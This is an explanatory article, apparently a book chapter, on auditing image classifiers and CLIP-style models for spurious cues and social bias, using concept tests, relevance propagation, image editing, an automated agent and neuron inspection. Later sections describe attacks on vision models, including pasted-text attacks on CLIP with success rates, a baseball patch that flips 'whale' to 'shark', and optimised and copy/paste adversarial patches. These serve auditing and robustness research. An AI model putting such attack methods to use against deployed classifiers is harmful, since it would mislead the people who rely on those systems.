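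An average score of 0.54 with the same spread would pass, at 3.0, although it is barely above one half. The auditor should also consider the size of the score and compare it with scores from random pictures used in place of the concept pictures. If the random pictures often score 0.78, the apron result means little. All 500 runs use the same pictures of women, so the auditor should repeat the test with a new set.

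Kim and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks, GoogLeNet and InceptionV3, whose labels include neither gender nor race. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the "apron" class. A race concept was relevant to "ping-pong ball", which gave quantitative support to what Stock and Cisse had noticed in example pictures. The influence of race grew in the layers closer to the output. With only 30 pictures per concept, the test showed that "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts tested. The check against random pictures worked as intended, rejecting a high score for "dotted" in the zebra class.

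The apron result means that moving the activations towards "female" tends to raise the "apron" score. To find out whether the network fails on men in aprons, an auditor would have to count its errors on pictures of them. The "female" direction may also capture more than gender. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" concept, pinstripes came first, presumably because the example pictures showed people in suits. If the women in an auditor's examples mostly have long hair or stand indoors, the "female" direction will partly measure long hair or indoor settings.

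TCAV can also help explain a known error. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often graded mild cases as moderate, and a type of aneurysm typical of higher grades had a fairly high TCAV score for the mild grade. The doctor they consulted wanted the network to rely less on these aneurysms.

Concept tests have a clear advantage over heatmaps because they give a number for the entire class. In a controlled test by Kim and colleagues, people using heatmaps correctly identified the more important of two cues only 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

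### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers are now built on a general image model such as CLIP, which was trained without class labels. A spurious cue in the general model can spread to every classifier built on that model. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for such cues. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025 as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*.

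With no class score to explain, Kauffmann and colleagues explained similarity. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on, and the similarity of pictures x and x′ is the sum of the products Φ_k(x) · Φ_k(x′). Their tool, BiLRP, runs relevance propagation on each number for both pictures and combines the results:

BiLRP = Σ_k LRP(Φ_k(x)) ⊗ LRP(Φ_k(x′))

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying each patch's share in one picture by each patch's share in the other. If a patch in one X-ray has a share of 3 in some number, and a patch in the other has a share of 2, that pair of patches gets 6 for that number. The pairs with the largest totals show which parts of the two pictures make the model rate them as similar.

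Kauffmann and colleagues trained a COVID-19 detector on top of PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. Its accuracy, averaged over positive and negative cases, was 88.6%. It was right on every test X-ray from the National Institutes of Health, but only 75.2% accurate on a more varied collection from GitHub. There it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative X-rays, or 40%, though the sample is too small for a precise rate. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP had matched pairs of COVID-19 X-rays by the writing on them. An auditor who knew the sources could have found the failure by counting errors for each source, but BiLRP needed no source labels and also suggested a cause.

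CLIP matched ordinary photographs of garbage trucks partly by a written logo in the corner. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching two altered crops of the same photograph, used the truck. In pictures of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people rather than the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues then measured the accuracy of classifiers built on each model when these cues no longer helped.

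| Model | Trucks, original pictures | Trucks, logo added to all | Fish, original pictures | Fish, only pictures with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Same design, trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The pattern fits the heatmaps well. Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training methods more than the data. A person in the centre of a photograph tends to appear in both crops, which makes the crops easy to match, and text and faces help CLIP match pictures to captions. When the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the trucks with logos returned to 85.0%, which is good evidence that text caused the drop.

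Researchers found another kind of cue in detectors that learn from pictures of flawless products and flag anything unusual. A simple detector missed 4% of the defects, but 26% after they switched to a better method of shrinking the pictures. They adapted relevance propagation to separate coarse from fine detail and found that the detector relied heavily on fine pixel noise, which the better method smooths away. They could not have discovered this by looking at any single region of the picture.

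### Removing patches from a vision transformer

LIME replaces hidden patches with grey, and a classifier may react to the grey itself. A vision transformer allows a cleaner test because it can process a picture with some patches missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) uses this to measure how much a model relies on anything outside the object.

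Their transformer uses 196 patches per picture and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. They remove one token at a time and record how far the probability of the correct label falls:

Δ_k = (probability with all tokens) − (probability without token k)

They then use two indices to compare tokens outside the object's box with tokens inside it. One divides the average Δ outside by the average Δ inside, and the other divides the largest Δ outside by the largest Δ inside. A value above 1 means the surroundings influenced the prediction more than the object did.

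Suppose the object covers 40 tokens with an average Δ of 0.002 and a maximum of 0.02. The other 156 tokens average 0.0005, but one of them covers a watermark and has a Δ of 0.06. The watermark raises the maximum index to 3, but the average index is only 0.25, so someone who checked only the average would miss it.

Kang and colleagues found that, on ImageNet, transformers of the same design relied on spurious cues to very different degrees depending on how they were trained. In some classes, several models relied strongly on the surroundings in many of the same pictures, often because of watermarks or background objects. This suggests that the dataset is at fault and that switching models may not help.

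The method needs a box around each object, and Kang and colleagues apply it only to pictures that the model labels correctly. It can also miss a cue that covers several tokens. If a watermark covers three tokens and the model can recognise it from any two, removing one token changes almost nothing. Because the method treats everything inside the box as legitimate, it can't detect when a model uses people's faces to classify them as doctors.

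### An order of work for an auditor

The cheapest checks should come first, and an auditor should treat every heatmap as a lead until a change to the pictures confirms it.

1. Count the training pictures and the errors by every label available, such as hospital, camera or gender. This takes little time and would have caught the doctor and nurse imbalance.
2. Draw heatmaps for all the pictures in a class, including those the model gets right, since a spurious cue usually produces correct answers. Grad-CAM or HiResCAM is quick for convolutional networks, and token removal suits transformers. Relevance propagation is worth the extra work when the cue may be small, and LIME is the choice when only the outputs are available.
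3. Group the heatmaps and look at several from each group, especially the small groups.
4. Write down what the suspected cue is. If it has no fixed place, run TCAV on several layers, with random concepts for comparison.
5. Change the cue in real pictures, leave the rest alone, and count how often the label changes.

The outputs of these tools support different conclusions.

| Output | What an auditor may conclude | What remains open |
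|---|---|---|
| High LIME weight | Hiding this patch tends to lower the score for this picture | Which property of the patch matters, and whether it matters in other pictures |
| Bright Grad-CAM area | Patterns that favour the label are active around here | Whether this exact place raised the score |
| High relevance | This area received a large share of the score under the chosen rule | How far the score would fall if the area changed |
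| Separate group of heatmaps | The evidence has a similar layout in many pictures | Whether that evidence is legitimate |
| High TCAV score | Moving towards the concept raises the score in most pictures of the class | How much it rises, and whether something that goes with the concept is responsible |
| Token index above 1 | Patches outside the box influenced this prediction more | Whether the outside evidence is spurious |

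A clean set of heatmaps is weak evidence that a model has no bias, particularly if the set is small. If a cue affects 2% of the pictures and an auditor looks at 50 at random, the chance of seeing no affected pictures is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. The auditor would have to look at 149 to bring this below 5%, and would still have to recognise the cue.

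## Finding bias by comparing and editing images

An auditor using heatmaps still has to choose which pictures to study, and most pictures in a class look unremarkable. The auditor can compare the pictures a classifier labels most securely with those it almost gets wrong. A cue that the classifier relies on should be common in the first group and rare in the second. This comparison only suggests a cue, so the auditor then has to edit the cue in real pictures and check whether the classifier's output changes.

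### Sorting pictures by how easily they flip

Stock and Cisse sorted the pictures in a class by running the repeated gradient attack on each one and counting the steps until its label changed. They treated pictures that kept the correct label after ten steps as typical of what the network had learned about the class, and those whose label changed after one step as atypical.

Suppose each step lowers the gap between the "basketball" score and the next-highest score by 1.5. A picture with a gap of 1 flips after one step, while a picture with a gap of 20 still has a gap of 5 after ten. In a deep network, the drop per step also varies between pictures, so the number of steps needed to flip a picture depends on both how confident the network is and how sensitive it is to small changes.

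An older method, MMD-critic, ignores the network's decisions. It compares pictures by the similarity k of their activations and chooses the set S, out of n pictures, that maximises:

(2 / n|S|) · Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (1 / |S|²) · Σ k(xⱼ, xₗ)

The first sum pairs every picture i with every chosen picture j, so it rewards choices that resemble the whole class. The second pairs the chosen pictures with each other, so it penalises near-duplicates. The atypical pictures are those that the chosen set represents worst.

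To compare the methods, Stock and Cisse showed people six classes, each represented by six pictures, and asked which class a new picture belonged to. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

| How the six pictures were chosen | Six typical | Three typical, three atypical |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 55.02% | 57.06% |
| MMD-critic | 53.18% | 50.64% |
| The network's confidence | 52.44% | 49.36% |

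People were right 49.80% of the time with six random pictures per class, so the best result is 7.3 points above random selection. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time, and more often for the best of six results. Adding atypical pictures lowered the score for two of the three methods, although Stock and Cisse write that it always helped. The study is weak evidence that pictures chosen using attacks are better than random ones, and it didn't test whether the pictures help people notice a bias.

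### The basketball pictures

Stock and Cisse then applied the method to ImageNet's "basketball" class, using ResNet-101. Some pictures show both Black and white people, so the columns can add up to more than 100%.

| Pictures with at least one | Training images | Typical images | Atypical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black person | 53% | 78% | about 20% |
| White person | 55% | 44% | 90% |

The basketball class is nearly balanced, with a Black person in 53% of its training images and a white person in 55%, yet the network's typical images for the class are not. Stock and Cisse suggest that Black people may appear more often in basketball pictures than in the other classes, though they didn't test this. Suppose 5% of all other pictures show a Black person and 40% show a white person. A Black person in a picture would then multiply the odds of "basketball" by 53/5, or 10.6, while a white person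 would multiply them by only 55/40, or about 1.4. A network can therefore learn to use race to recognize a balanced class if one race appears less often in the other classes.

The main weakness is that Stock and Cisse inspected "a reduced subset" of images and didn't report its size. Their percentages could come from as few as nine typical images (seven with a Black person) and ten atypical ones (two with a Black person). If the samples were that small, a difference this large between the two groups would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The comparison with the training images would be much weaker, since nine random training images would include seven or more with a Black person about 12% of the time. These calculations assume that nobody chose the subset by looking at the images.

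To check the result, Stock and Cisse collected pairs of similar photographs from the internet whose main visible difference was the people's skin colour. The network labelled every photograph of a Black person "basketball" and gave the matching photographs other labels.

The pairs are better evidence than the percentages because they hold much of the scene constant. But two photographs of different people also differ in pose, clothing, lighting and background, and the researchers don't say how many pairs they tried. The writing on jerseys may be another cue. In the researchers' heatmap of a correctly labelled basketball picture, the first region marked includes the writing on the player's jersey, followed by the ball. If the Black players in the pairs more often wore printed jerseys, that could explain part of the result.

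The same approach turned up other suspected cues. The network often labelled pictures of Asian people in red clothes "ping-pong ball" and pictures of street lamps against a blue sky "traffic light". The street lamp example shows that the method isn't limited to social bias, although a person still has to recognise what the selected pictures have in common.

### Changing one thing at a time

Editing a photograph gives a closer match than searching for a second one. Let x₁ be a version of a picture with some attribute and x₀ a version without it, identical in every other way. If s is the classifier's score for a label, the effect of the attribute on that picture is:

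effect = s(x₁) − s(x₀)

The auditor averages the change in probability over many pictures. Suppose changing the skin tone in 200 basketball pictures lowers the average probability of "basketball" from 0.71 to 0.64, a drop of 0.07, and changes the label of 18 pictures, or 9%.

A trained classifier is a fixed function of the pixels, so the edit must have caused any change in the score. Causal claims are therefore much easier to establish for a classifier than for a patient or a society. It remains uncertain, though, which property of the edit changed the score. For example, erasing an object can leave a blur, which may affect the score just as LIME's grey patches can.

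Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, dealt with this by adding a control. They studied models that answer yes-or-no questions about pictures, and measured reliance on a cue as:

reliance = error rate after a misleading edit − error rate after a control edit

One study tested whether models rely on the surrounding scene by erasing an object, leaving the things that usually appear with it, and asking whether the object was there. As a control, it used the same edited picture but asked about an unrelated object that was also absent. Suppose a model wrongly reports a keyboard on 35% of desks after the keyboard is erased, and a giraffe on 5% of them. Its reliance on the scene is then 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. The subtraction removes the effect of the model's general tendency to answer "yes" and much of its reaction to the damaged picture. In a check on two models, placebo edits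 changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

The measurements also predicted behaviour on unedited photographs. Reliance on the scene predicted which models would report absent objects in ordinary pictures, even after accounting for their tendency to answer "yes". Reliance on a digitally pasted word predicted which models would be misled by the real sticky notes in the SCAM photographs. The rank correlation was 0.93 across nine models that Mohammad and Younis had not used to design the measure. Reliance on text was a poor predictor of reliance on the scene, so an auditor has to test each cue separately.

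### Edits that change too much

Many editing programs search automatically for a change that flips the label, much as an attacker does, so they can produce an adversarial perturbation that gives no information about bias. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that one of the strongest such programs reliably flipped a hair-colour classifier's label, but often by painting masks and textures that no longer looked like part of a face. Standard measures of edit quality can fail to detect this problem, because a perturbation that fools several networks scores well on them.

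Attributes that change together cause a different problem. Bender and colleagues trained their hair-colour classifier on celebrity photographs in which blond hair was correlated with being female and wearing heavy makeup. An editing program that takes the most direct route to the other label changes hair, gender and makeup at once. The change in label then shows that at least one of these attributes affects the classifier, but not which one.

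Their own program, DiDAE, changes one component at a time. It converts a picture into a list of numbers z with a pretrained model such as CLIP, and approximates z as a sum of directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a strength c. To edit component k, it computes:

z′ = z + (new cₖ − old cₖ) · vₖ

The new strength is the highest or lowest value among real validation pictures, which keeps that component within a realistic range. An image generator then redraws the picture from z′, keeping details that z doesn't determine, such as the pose. On the celebrity photographs, DiDAE could change hair colour and gender separately.

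However, separating attributes completely isn't always right. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) distinguishes edits that change only the target attribute from edits that also change the attributes it normally affects. An auditor testing whether a classifier fails older people should let the hair turn grey as the skin wrinkles, but should leave the hair unchanged when testing whether wrinkles alone matter. The same choice is harder for race. An edit to skin tone leaves hair and facial features unchanged, so finding no effect would not rule out racial bias.

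The attribute an auditor names may also poorly match what the classifier uses. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, searched a classifier of celebrity photographs for internal directions that affected its decisions. These directions only partly matched the dataset's gender label. An auditor who edited gender as the dataset defines it would therefore test only part of the cue the classifier uses.

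### An agent that proposes and tests cues

Editing still requires someone to think of the cue. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, gave this job to a language model that can also look at pictures. Their agent, SAIA, works in rounds:

1. It looks at the real pictures that get the highest scores for a label and lists possible cues.
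2. It writes code to generate new pictures or edit existing ones, varies the suspected cues, and records the classifier's scores.
3. It states a conclusion, such as "the model relies on corporate settings".
4. A separate language model uses the conclusion to describe 20 new pictures of the object, ten that should score high and ten that should score low. An image generator draws them, and the classifier scores them.
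5. If the average scores of the two sets are too close, SAIA looks for what the high-scoring pictures share and begins another round.

Runs are limited to ten rounds, and most stop after two to four. A ten-round run costs about $3, and each round takes 10 to 20 minutes. The agent needs only the classifier's scores.

In one run, SAIA examined a detector for suits. It tested black suits and office settings and concluded that the detector relied on corporate settings. But some of the new office pictures scored low and some pictures set elsewhere scored high, so SAIA started again. It compared male with female wearers and found that the detector relied on a man wearing the suit rather than the setting. In the final check that Li and colleagues show, the pictures expected to score high got 0.75, 0.65 and 0.72, and those expected to score low got 0.27, 0.19 and 0.17.

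### How well the agent works

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 detectors with 18 kinds of reliance, including colour, material, background, age and gender. They built each detector from an object detector, whose score is O, and a second model that checks for the cue:

- If the object is absent, the score is a random number between 0 and 0.1.
- If the object and the cue are both present, the score is O.
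- If only the object is present, the score is (1 − α) · O.

If a bird detector relies on beaches and α = 0.9, a bird that scores 0.80 on a beach scores 0.08 in a forest. With α = 0.5, it scores 0.40. Some detectors have rules that go against stereotypes, such as an apron detector that favours men, to check that the agent isn't just guessing familiar biases.

The main measure is how well a description predicts scores on new pictures. If nine of ten pictures expected to score high do so, and seven of ten expected to score low do so, the description scores 0.80. SAIA's results improved over successive rounds, with both strong and weak reliance, and ended above three alternatives that do not revise their conclusions:

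- a method that only describes the highest-scoring pictures
- a single agent that runs experiments but doesn't check its conclusion
- the best answer from ten such agents

The single agent follows the design of MAIA, SAIA's 2024 predecessor from MIT. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, MAIA has a wider range of tasks, labeling components inside vision models, cleaning up image classifiers and searching for hidden biases. Li and colleagues gave their MAIA-style agent the same tools and language model as SAIA, so the difference in results comes from the checking and revising.

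The measure somewhat favours SAIA, because the agent revises its answers using a very similar test. But the researchers also used this measure to pick the best of the ten agents, and SAIA still did better. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the true rule. When the reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's description over each alternative's 59% to 62% of the time, a real but modest gain over the 50% that would mean no preference.

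SAIA and the MAIA-style agent differed more on detectors with two cues. SAIA found both cues in four of five cases when the detector needed both, but in only one of five when either was enough. The MAIA-style agent never found both. For a detector that responded to benches that were wooden or on a beach, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches in natural settings. Missing alternative cues is a serious limitation because trained classifiers often have several cues that can each produce the right label.

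The benchmark is also easier than a real audit because each detector follows a short, handwritten rule, whereas a trained classifier may combine many weak cues that have no simple description.

SAIA's results depend on its image generator too. When Li and colleagues replaced half of the images it requested with blank ones, the agent detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials. Bias in the generator is harder to detect. Their generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie", so its images rarely showed how a tie detector treated women. SAIA still found the detector's reliance on men, but needed more rounds. It also did worse on the detectors that went against stereotypes, which Li and colleagues attribute to the language model's own expectations.

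### What it found in CLIP and YOLOv8

Li and colleagues then ran SAIA on CLIP and on YOLOv8, a 2023 model that locates and names objects in driving scenes. They checked each finding on real photographs with and without the cue. The table gives average scores for four of the findings.

| Label | Cue | Generated pictures, with and without cue | Real photographs, with and without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
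| Teacher (CLIP) | Classroom | 0.22 and 0.17 | 0.25 and 0.23 |
| Scientist (CLIP) | Traditional laboratory | 0.22 and 0.16 | 0.21 and 0.17 |
| Biker (YOLOv8) | View from behind or at 45 degrees | 0.35 and 0.32 | 0.18 and 0.03 |
| Pedestrian (YOLOv8) | Walking at a crossing | 0.54 and 0.33 | 0.49 and 0.07 |

CLIP's scores measure how closely a picture matches a phrase, while YOLOv8's measure confidence in a detection, so their scores aren't comparable. All four differences go in the same direction in both kinds of picture. A fifth finding, about how CLIP recognises wine glasses, nearly disappeared on real photographs, where the scores were 0.21 and 0.20.

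The pedestrian result would matter most in practice, since a car must also detect people who cross away from crosswalks. One plausible cause is a dataset with many pedestrians on crosswalks, which *BiasEdit* (2026) uses as its example of how a network can learn to rely on the crosswalk. But the real photographs with and without a crosswalk are not matched pairs. People away from crosswalks may also be smaller, darker or partly hidden, and any of these could lower the score. To isolate the effect of the crosswalk, an auditor would have to remove the crosswalk from the same photographs and leave the people unchanged.

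### Newer searches for unknown cues

A language model can test only the cues it generates. Bender and colleagues avoid this limit by starting from a ready-made list of 6,144 features that a sparse autoencoder found in CLIP. Their program selects the features that best predict a classifier's scores and edits them in real pictures. It counts a flip only if the actual classifier changes its label on the edited picture and the intended feature changed in the intended direction.

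In a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, a feature automatically named "hertfordshire" had the second-highest number of predicted flips, 309, but only four passed these checks. In a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, the search found that rail tracks influenced the label, which nobody had reported before. The classifier labelled some pictures of empty track "freight car".

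The cue had little effect on ordinary test pictures. Among those showing tracks, the classifier mislabelled one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. The edits also often redrew the whole scene instead of only adding or removing rails. The finding is good evidence that something about a view down a railway line affects the classifier, but weaker evidence that the rails themselves do.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) describes a search that needs neither a classification task nor labels. It gives an image-text model a phrase, retrieves the best-matching pictures, and looks for things that appear more often in them than in the whole collection. For the phrase "good person", one model favoured smiling faces. For "person", the model AIMv2 favoured Asian women, Asian men and people who were smiling. Of 15 such associations that were large enough to test on a second collection of faces, 14 had the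 same direction, so they are unlikely to come from a quirk of the first collection. But smiling portraits may also be sharper or better lit, and only editing the smile could show whether the model responds to the smile itself.

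## Finding weaknesses in the network's internal features

Comparing and editing pictures requires only the classifier's outputs, but an auditor who also has the weights can look for features inside the network that support the wrong label. Researchers have found attacks and biases this way. A suspicious feature may have little effect on the output, though, so auditors still need to test each finding on pictures.

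### Drawing what a neuron responds to

The simplest way to study a neuron is to look at the pictures that activate it most. These pictures may have several things in common, though. If they all show dogs on grass, the neuron could be responding to the dogs or to the grass. Feature visualisation avoids this problem by building a new picture. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, start from random noise and repeatedly change the pixels x in the direction that raises the neuron's activation a:

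x ← x + η · ∇ₓ a(x)

The constant η sets the size of each step. The calculation is the same as in a gradient attack, except that it raises a neuron's activation instead of the score for a wrong label. It can also produce a picture representing a whole class by raising the class score. Raising the raw score gives better pictures than raising the softmax probability, possibly because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to lower the scores of the other classes.

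Without restrictions, the result also looks like an attack. The picture fills with fine noise that activates the neuron strongly but means nothing to a person. Researchers have three main ways to prevent this:

- They penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which removes noise but also weakens real edges.
- They shift, rotate or resize the picture slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain.
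- They build the picture with a model that has learned what real photographs look like. This gives the most realistic results, but it is hard to tell which details came from the network under study and which from the other model.

All three suppress the faint patterns that most adversarial examples use. Feature visualisation is therefore better at finding weaknesses that a person could see and describe.

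A single drawing can also mislead. One drawing of a neuron in GoogLeNet showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. When Olah and colleagues made several drawings and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. Real pictures supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

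### Mapping a million activations

A layer has hundreds of neurons, and they usually work in combination. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, therefore drew the combinations that occur in real pictures. They made an atlas of a GoogLeNet layer as follows:

1. Run a million random ImageNet training pictures through the network and record the layer's activations at one random position in each.
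2. Arrange the million records on a flat map with UMAP, a program that places similar lists of numbers close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the activations in each cell.
4. Draw each average with feature visualisation.
5. Work out which class each cell supports most and label the cell with it.

For the last step, they estimate how much the activations h at one position contribute to the score S of a class:

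contribution = h · ∇ₕS

Suppose a position has two neurons with activations of 2 and 1. If the "shark" score rises by 0.5 for each unit of the first and falls by 0.3 for each unit of the second, the position contributes 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7 to the score. This calculation is exact in the last layer before the scores, because the scores depend linearly on that layer's activations, but only approximate in earlier layers.

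The atlas of a middle layer had regions for fur, water, fruit, printed text and people. ImageNet has few classes for people, so the cells that showed people mostly supported classes for things they wear or use, such as "bow tie" and "hammer". The people in these cells had a uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training pictures.

An auditor can also make an atlas for one class by keeping only the activations that contribute to it. Carter (2019) describes the atlas for "ibex", a wild goat. It shows horns and brown fur, but also rocky hillsides, which suggests that the network uses the scenery.

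### From the atlas to a baseball

To find out what separates two similar classes, Carter and colleagues arranged activations from left to right by which class they supported more. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one drawing on the shark side looked like a baseball. The activations behind it also supported several kinds of ball, "baseball" most strongly. The researchers concluded that the same feature responded to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

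If this explanation is right, adding a baseball to a picture of a whale should make the network more likely to label it a shark. The researchers pasted a small baseball into a picture of a grey whale, and the top label changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the label changed to "baseball".

Other comparisons gave similar leads. A round, shiny shape helped separate "scuba diver" from "snorkel", although it supported "steam locomotive" most strongly. The network was apparently using a locomotive feature to recognise air tanks. In the atlas, noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan" only slightly. As this suggested, pasting noodles into a picture of a frying pan had a weaker effect.

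The researchers then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 ImageNet training pictures of the starting class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about two-fifths of the pictures. Choosing the best of the four corners and the most effective size raised the rate to about half.

A patch also covers part of the original object, and a half-hidden whale might look like a shark even without the stitching. The researchers therefore compared every patch with a patch of random noise, which hides the whale in the same way but contains no stitching.

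The baseball case is good evidence that the atlas revealed something real about the network, because the researchers predicted a specific and unlikely error before they tested it. The success rates are weaker evidence of how common such weaknesses are, because the researchers chose the comparisons and patches by eye and tested one network. They also report that some comparisons and drawings did not lead to a working patch, and that adversarial patches like the "toaster" sticker work far more reliably.

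An atlas can miss faults. It shows only activations from the sampled pictures, and the average in each cell can hide rare ones. If a cell averages 200 activations and four of them come from watermarks, the drawing will mostly show the other 196. The flat map also loses most of the information about how features combine. The layout changes from one network to the next, so an auditor can't easily compare a model's atlas before and after retraining.

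### An attack and a bias in the same CLIP model

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied neurons near the output of CLIP's image encoder using pictures of printed English words, feature visualisation, and the real pictures that activated each neuron most. They could interpret 76% of the 50 neurons they sampled. Another 18% responded to several things that were each understandable but unrelated to one another, and the remaining 6% were unexplained.

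Many neurons responded to both an object and words about it. The finance neuron, for example, responded to piggy banks and to the text "$$$". This suggested that adding text to a picture could make the model mislabel it. The researchers tested this attack by pasting text into eight places in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. An attack succeeded if it changed the top label to the intended one.

| Pasted text | Intended label | Success rate | How the researchers found the text |
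|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% | From a neuron |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% | From a list of class names |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% | From a neuron |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% | From a neuron |

The text changed only about 7% to 8% of the pixels. An attacker could have found the "shark" attack without looking inside the model, since the class name is the obvious thing to try. The neurons were more useful for finding text that isn't in the class name, such as the dollar signs.

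The same inspection revealed biases. OpenAI reports a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Inspection has an advantage over a concept test here because nobody had to suspect these links in advance.

Goh and colleagues checked the link with terrorism across all the neurons in the layer. They recorded the activations for a picture of each word, subtracted the average over 10,000 English words, and compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" had a similarity of 0.52, the highest for "Terrorist" with any word that didn't contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" had a similarity of about 0.98, but only because all the pictures showed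 black text on a white background.

Auditors can miss a bias if they look only at the pictures that activate a neuron most. The researchers labelled more than 400 pictures that activated an East Africa neuron to different degrees. The strongest activations came mainly from flags, country names and other national symbols, but medium activations, which are much more common, came mostly from people's ethnicity. An auditor who looked only at the top ten pictures would probably have concluded that the neuron responds to flags.

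### What a neuron's response proves

A neuron's response to a picture shows that the network represents something in it, but isn't enough to predict the change in output, because other neurons can cancel the neuron's effect. Suppose the score for the caption "a terrorist" is 0.5 times the activation of a terrorism neuron minus 0.4 times that of a street-market neuron. If a photograph of a market in Cairo raises both activations by 2, the score rises by 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. An auditor who looked only at the terrorism neuron would expect a rise of 1.0.

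Goh and colleagues describe neurons for sensitive topics as a warning sign, not proof of prejudice. They point out that a neuron for hateful content might help CLIP match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. Whether the neuron does harm depends on how the rest of the model uses it.

Changing the neuron directly gives stronger evidence. The researchers calculated which image neurons contribute to phrases such as "I feel jealous". They then increased the activation of the top neuron for each emotion while CLIP processed a blank image, and the score for the matching word rose. The same calculations linked "accepted" to an LGBT neuron, "confident" to a neuron for overweight people and "pressured" to one for Asian culture. Such neurons can therefore affect the output, though a blank image is a poor substitute for a photograph of a person.

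The pasted dollar signs show that the text changes the label, but they don't isolate the effect of the finance neuron, because the text may activate other neurons too. A comparable test for the Middle East neuron would use matched photographs of people from different groups and compare how often CLIP labels each group "terrorist".

Failing to find a neuron for a concept doesn't show that the network hasn't learned the concept. OpenAI noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but found no San Francisco neuron. CLIP probably stores this information across many neurons, and it could store a bias in the same way.

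### Building an attack that people can describe

Another approach starts from the error and works back to the feature that causes it. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, used an image generator called BigGAN to make adversarial patches that contain recognisable shapes. They changed the generator's internal activations by an amount δ, which altered objects and textures in the patch instead of single pixels. They chose the δ that minimises:

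average loss for the target label + R(δ)

The average covers random photographs, patch positions and distortions such as blur and rotation, so the patch has to work in many settings. R penalises fine noise. For some patches, R also rewards a realistic look and a resemblance to any class other than the target. Without this last condition, the easiest way to make a network classify an image as a fly might be to make the patch look like a fly.

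In their main example, the researchers looked for patches that made a ResNet50 network label bees "fly". The patches showed coloured balls, so they pasted a photograph of a traffic light beside a bee. The network labelled the original picture "bee" with 55% confidence and the new one "fly" with 97% confidence.

A generated patch may contain coloured balls but fool the network through a faint pattern that nobody notices. Nobody optimised the pasted photograph of the traffic light against the network, so its success makes the visible colours or shapes a much more likely cause. The researchers similarly found that blue objects could make the network confuse Indian elephants with African ones.

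These cases prove that such errors exist, but not how often they occur. The researchers tried up to ten natural pictures for most of the attacks and displayed the six photographs, out of 50, on which each attack worked best.

Casper and colleagues also used feature visualisation on the "fly" and "African elephant" classes. The fly images showed little sign of traffic lights, and the elephant images had no extra blue. Feature visualisation shows what is typical of a class, whereas the patch search is designed to find whatever makes the network label a bee as a fly. Bees and flies share most of their features, so something unlike a fly can change the label.

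The method can also find social bias. Patches built to produce the label "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, which suggests that the network partly used skin to recognise the clothing. To confirm this, an auditor would have to change the skin in real pictures while keeping the clothing the same.

### Finding natural pictures with the same effect

Someone still had to look at the coloured balls and think of a traffic light. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated this step with a program called SNAFUE. Given a starting class and a target label, SNAFUE works as follows:

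1. It builds ten adversarial patches with the image generator.
2. It runs the patches and 265,457 natural pictures through the network and records their activations in the layer before the class scores.
3. It selects the 300 natural pictures whose activations are most similar to those of the patches, leaving out any that have the target label among the network's ten most likely labels.
4. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 pictures of the starting class.
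5. It keeps the ten that raise the target label's probability most.

The third step cuts the number of pictures the program has to paste from 265,457 to 300. It also removes pictures that the network already associates with the target label when they appear alone, so the remaining ones are more surprising.

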